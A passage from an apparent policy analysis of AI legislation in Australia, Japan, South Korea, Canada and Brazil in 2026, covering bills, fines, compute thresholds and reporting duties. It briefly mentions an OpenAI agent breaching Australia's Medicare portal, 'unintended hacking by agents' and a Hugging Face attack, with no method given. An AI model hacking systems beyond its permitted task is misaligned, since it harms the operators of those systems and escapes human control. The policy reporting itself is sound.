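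But Australia may already have been changing course. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said in September that the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities on AI safety. He planned to introduce a bill on AI safety and data center standards by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report based on Australian coverage. Charlton had an obvious reason to claim consistency, since his government had dropped its guardrails nine months earlier. Still, if officials were already working on standards, the breach strengthened an existing plan.

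In November Albanese said the government would introduce its legislation in 2027, later than Charlton had planned. The delay may be worthwhile, because a bill that creates a new regulator and may include criminal penalties takes longer to write, but it also gives companies more time to lobby and the public more time to lose interest. Labor lacks a majority in the Senate, so it will need votes from the Greens or the opposition.

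Similar incidents elsewhere in the same summer might have pushed Australia to act even without the breach. Japan's government also proposed penalties in November 2026, without a known breach of this kind in Japan. In Britain, the attack on the benefits department had not led to a frontier bill by early December, but it was only days old and looked more like criminals using AI than an agent acting on its own.

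The Medicare breach therefore most likely affected the content of Australia's plans. Late reporting and unintended hacking by agents were hard to leave out because both had just happened to the government. This is some of the best evidence outside the United States that lawmakers act on a concrete danger, but so far it consists of a government announcement, and Parliament has not yet had a bill to vote on.

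### Japan adds penalties to a voluntary law

Japan's AI act of May 2025 was written mainly to encourage the use of AI. It lets the government investigate companies and give them guidance, but companies can refuse to answer, and some have. In April 2026 a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked for penalties. CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount* attributes the request to deepfakes and to AI systems that copied protected work, such as anime characters.

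The government then turned its attention to hacking. In June it revised its AI plan in response to models such as Mythos and gave its AI Safety Institute a larger role in evaluating them, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). On November 27 a government panel outlined an amendment to the 2025 act. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) links the amendment to a rise in cyberattacks that use AI.

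The amendment would cover high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, including foreign ones. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The outline does not set a reporting deadline but mentions those in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. American state laws have become models for a national law in Japan, although Congress has not yet passed one.

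Enforcement would be gradual:

1. The government recommends a correction.
2. If the company ignores it without a valid reason, the government issues an order.
3. If the company disobeys the order, or refuses a demand for information, it faces a penalty.

The newspaper *Nikkei* reported fines of up to 100 million yen, about $627,000, but the outline gives no figure. The panel also left open whether officials could inspect a company's premises. The duties apply only to services with Japanese users, so they would probably not cover a model that a company tests or uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

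Japan's ruling party wanted penalties for companies partly because of deepfakes and copyright, but the government's later proposal was mainly about cyberattacks and weapons. Mythos and the later incidents seem to have changed what the penalties are for, though they probably did not persuade Japanese politicians to support penalties in the first place.

### South Korea's threshold and small fines

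South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 to 1 in December 2024, less than two weeks after it had impeached the president. The act was easy to agree on because it offered the industry a great deal, including support for research, startups and data centers. Public concern about deepfakes also helped the case for rules. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the 3,411 online sex crime cases in a police crackdown over the following year involved deepfakes. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said the law passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going" (CoinGeek, *South Korea's AI Act comes into force with safety measures*, 2026).

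Most of the act concerns systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending, and labels on AI-generated content. But it also requires developers of high-performance AI to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor for safety incidents. The implementing decree applies these duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, and adds further criteria. The government said that no model in Korea or abroad yet qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Outside researchers had already estimated that a few models exceeded the computing threshold, so the other criteria probably excluded them.

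The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government can impose it only if a company ignores an order to correct a problem. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single day of violation is about 50 times as much. For at least the first year the government will not investigate or fine anyone. It can require large foreign companies to name a local representative whom it can contact. Two companies, OpenAI and Google, met the criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

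These terms are weak, but Korean lawmakers now have an act they can amend. Assembly members introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One from the opposition People Power Party would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, from the ruling Democratic Party, would make companies set limits on what their AI agents may do. Others would loosen the labeling rules, so the Assembly could weaken some parts of the act while strengthening others.

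### Canada gives up on a general AI law

Canada was the first of the six to propose a binding general AI law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of June 2022 would have required developers to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. It was part of a larger privacy bill, and it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the government proposed major changes to cover general-purpose systems. The governing Liberals had a minority of seats and could not hurry the committee studying the bill. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended this bill and every other unfinished government bill.

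The next government did not revive the act. In June 2026 it published a strategy that rules out a comprehensive AI law for now, according to Mondaq's *A Framework Without A Rulebook*. The government also introduced two narrower bills that month. One would make companies that run chatbots act "responsibly," for example by having a plan for users who talk about suicide. The other is a privacy bill that would allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). A new commission would enforce both, but officials expected that setting it up would take 18 months.

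The fines are large enough to matter to a frontier developer, but the duties do not cover catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Canada Proposes Major Reforms To Federal Laws Governing Privacy* lists the seven kinds of harmful content in the chatbot bill, which include material that leads a child to self-harm or incites violence, but not hacking or loss of control. Canadian politicians had a concrete allegation of the first kind of harm to consider. Kristie Carrier, a mother from New Brunswick, sued OpenAI that June, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her daughter's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment, and no court had tested the allegations, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

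After the summer's incidents, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Like Burnham, he emphasized cooperation with other countries.

### Brazil's bill waits in the Chamber

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies first passed an AI bill in 2021, by 413 to 15. It had nine articles of general principles and no details on how to enforce them, according to O Povo's *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta tecnologia de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). The Senate replaced it with a much longer bill, which would ban some uses of AI, regulate others by risk and create a supervisory system.

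Brazil's Senate passed its version of the bill on December 10, 2024. According to Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara*, the opposition got social media algorithms removed from the list of high-risk systems, and in exchange the government's allies kept the protection for writers and artists. Neither concession concerned catastrophic risk. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to assess each system's risks before putting it on the market, but they would do the assessment themselves. Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024) notes that for most other systems even this assessment would be optional.

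The bill then stalled in the Chamber. In May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, rejected calls to wait until 2027, and in June he promised a floor vote that month, before the election campaign began (Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026)). By November 5 the deputy responsible for the bill had still not filed his report, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The copyright rules that helped the bill pass the Senate may now be delaying it, because they would make developers pay for protected material used in training. If the Chamber amends the bill, it must return to the Senate.

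American pressure is another possible cause, but tariffs evidently did not stop deputies from regulating American companies when the government and the Chamber's leaders wanted a vote. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry that covered digital trade. On December 3 the Chamber still voted 311 to 160 for a different bill, opposed by the main American business lobby, that lets Brazil's competition authority impose special duties on the largest technology platforms. That bill was the government's own, and an urgency procedure had let it skip committee review since March.

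Brazil's new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber's rules allow the AI bill to carry over because it came from the Senate. Its supporters will not have to start again, unlike the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, who may have to.
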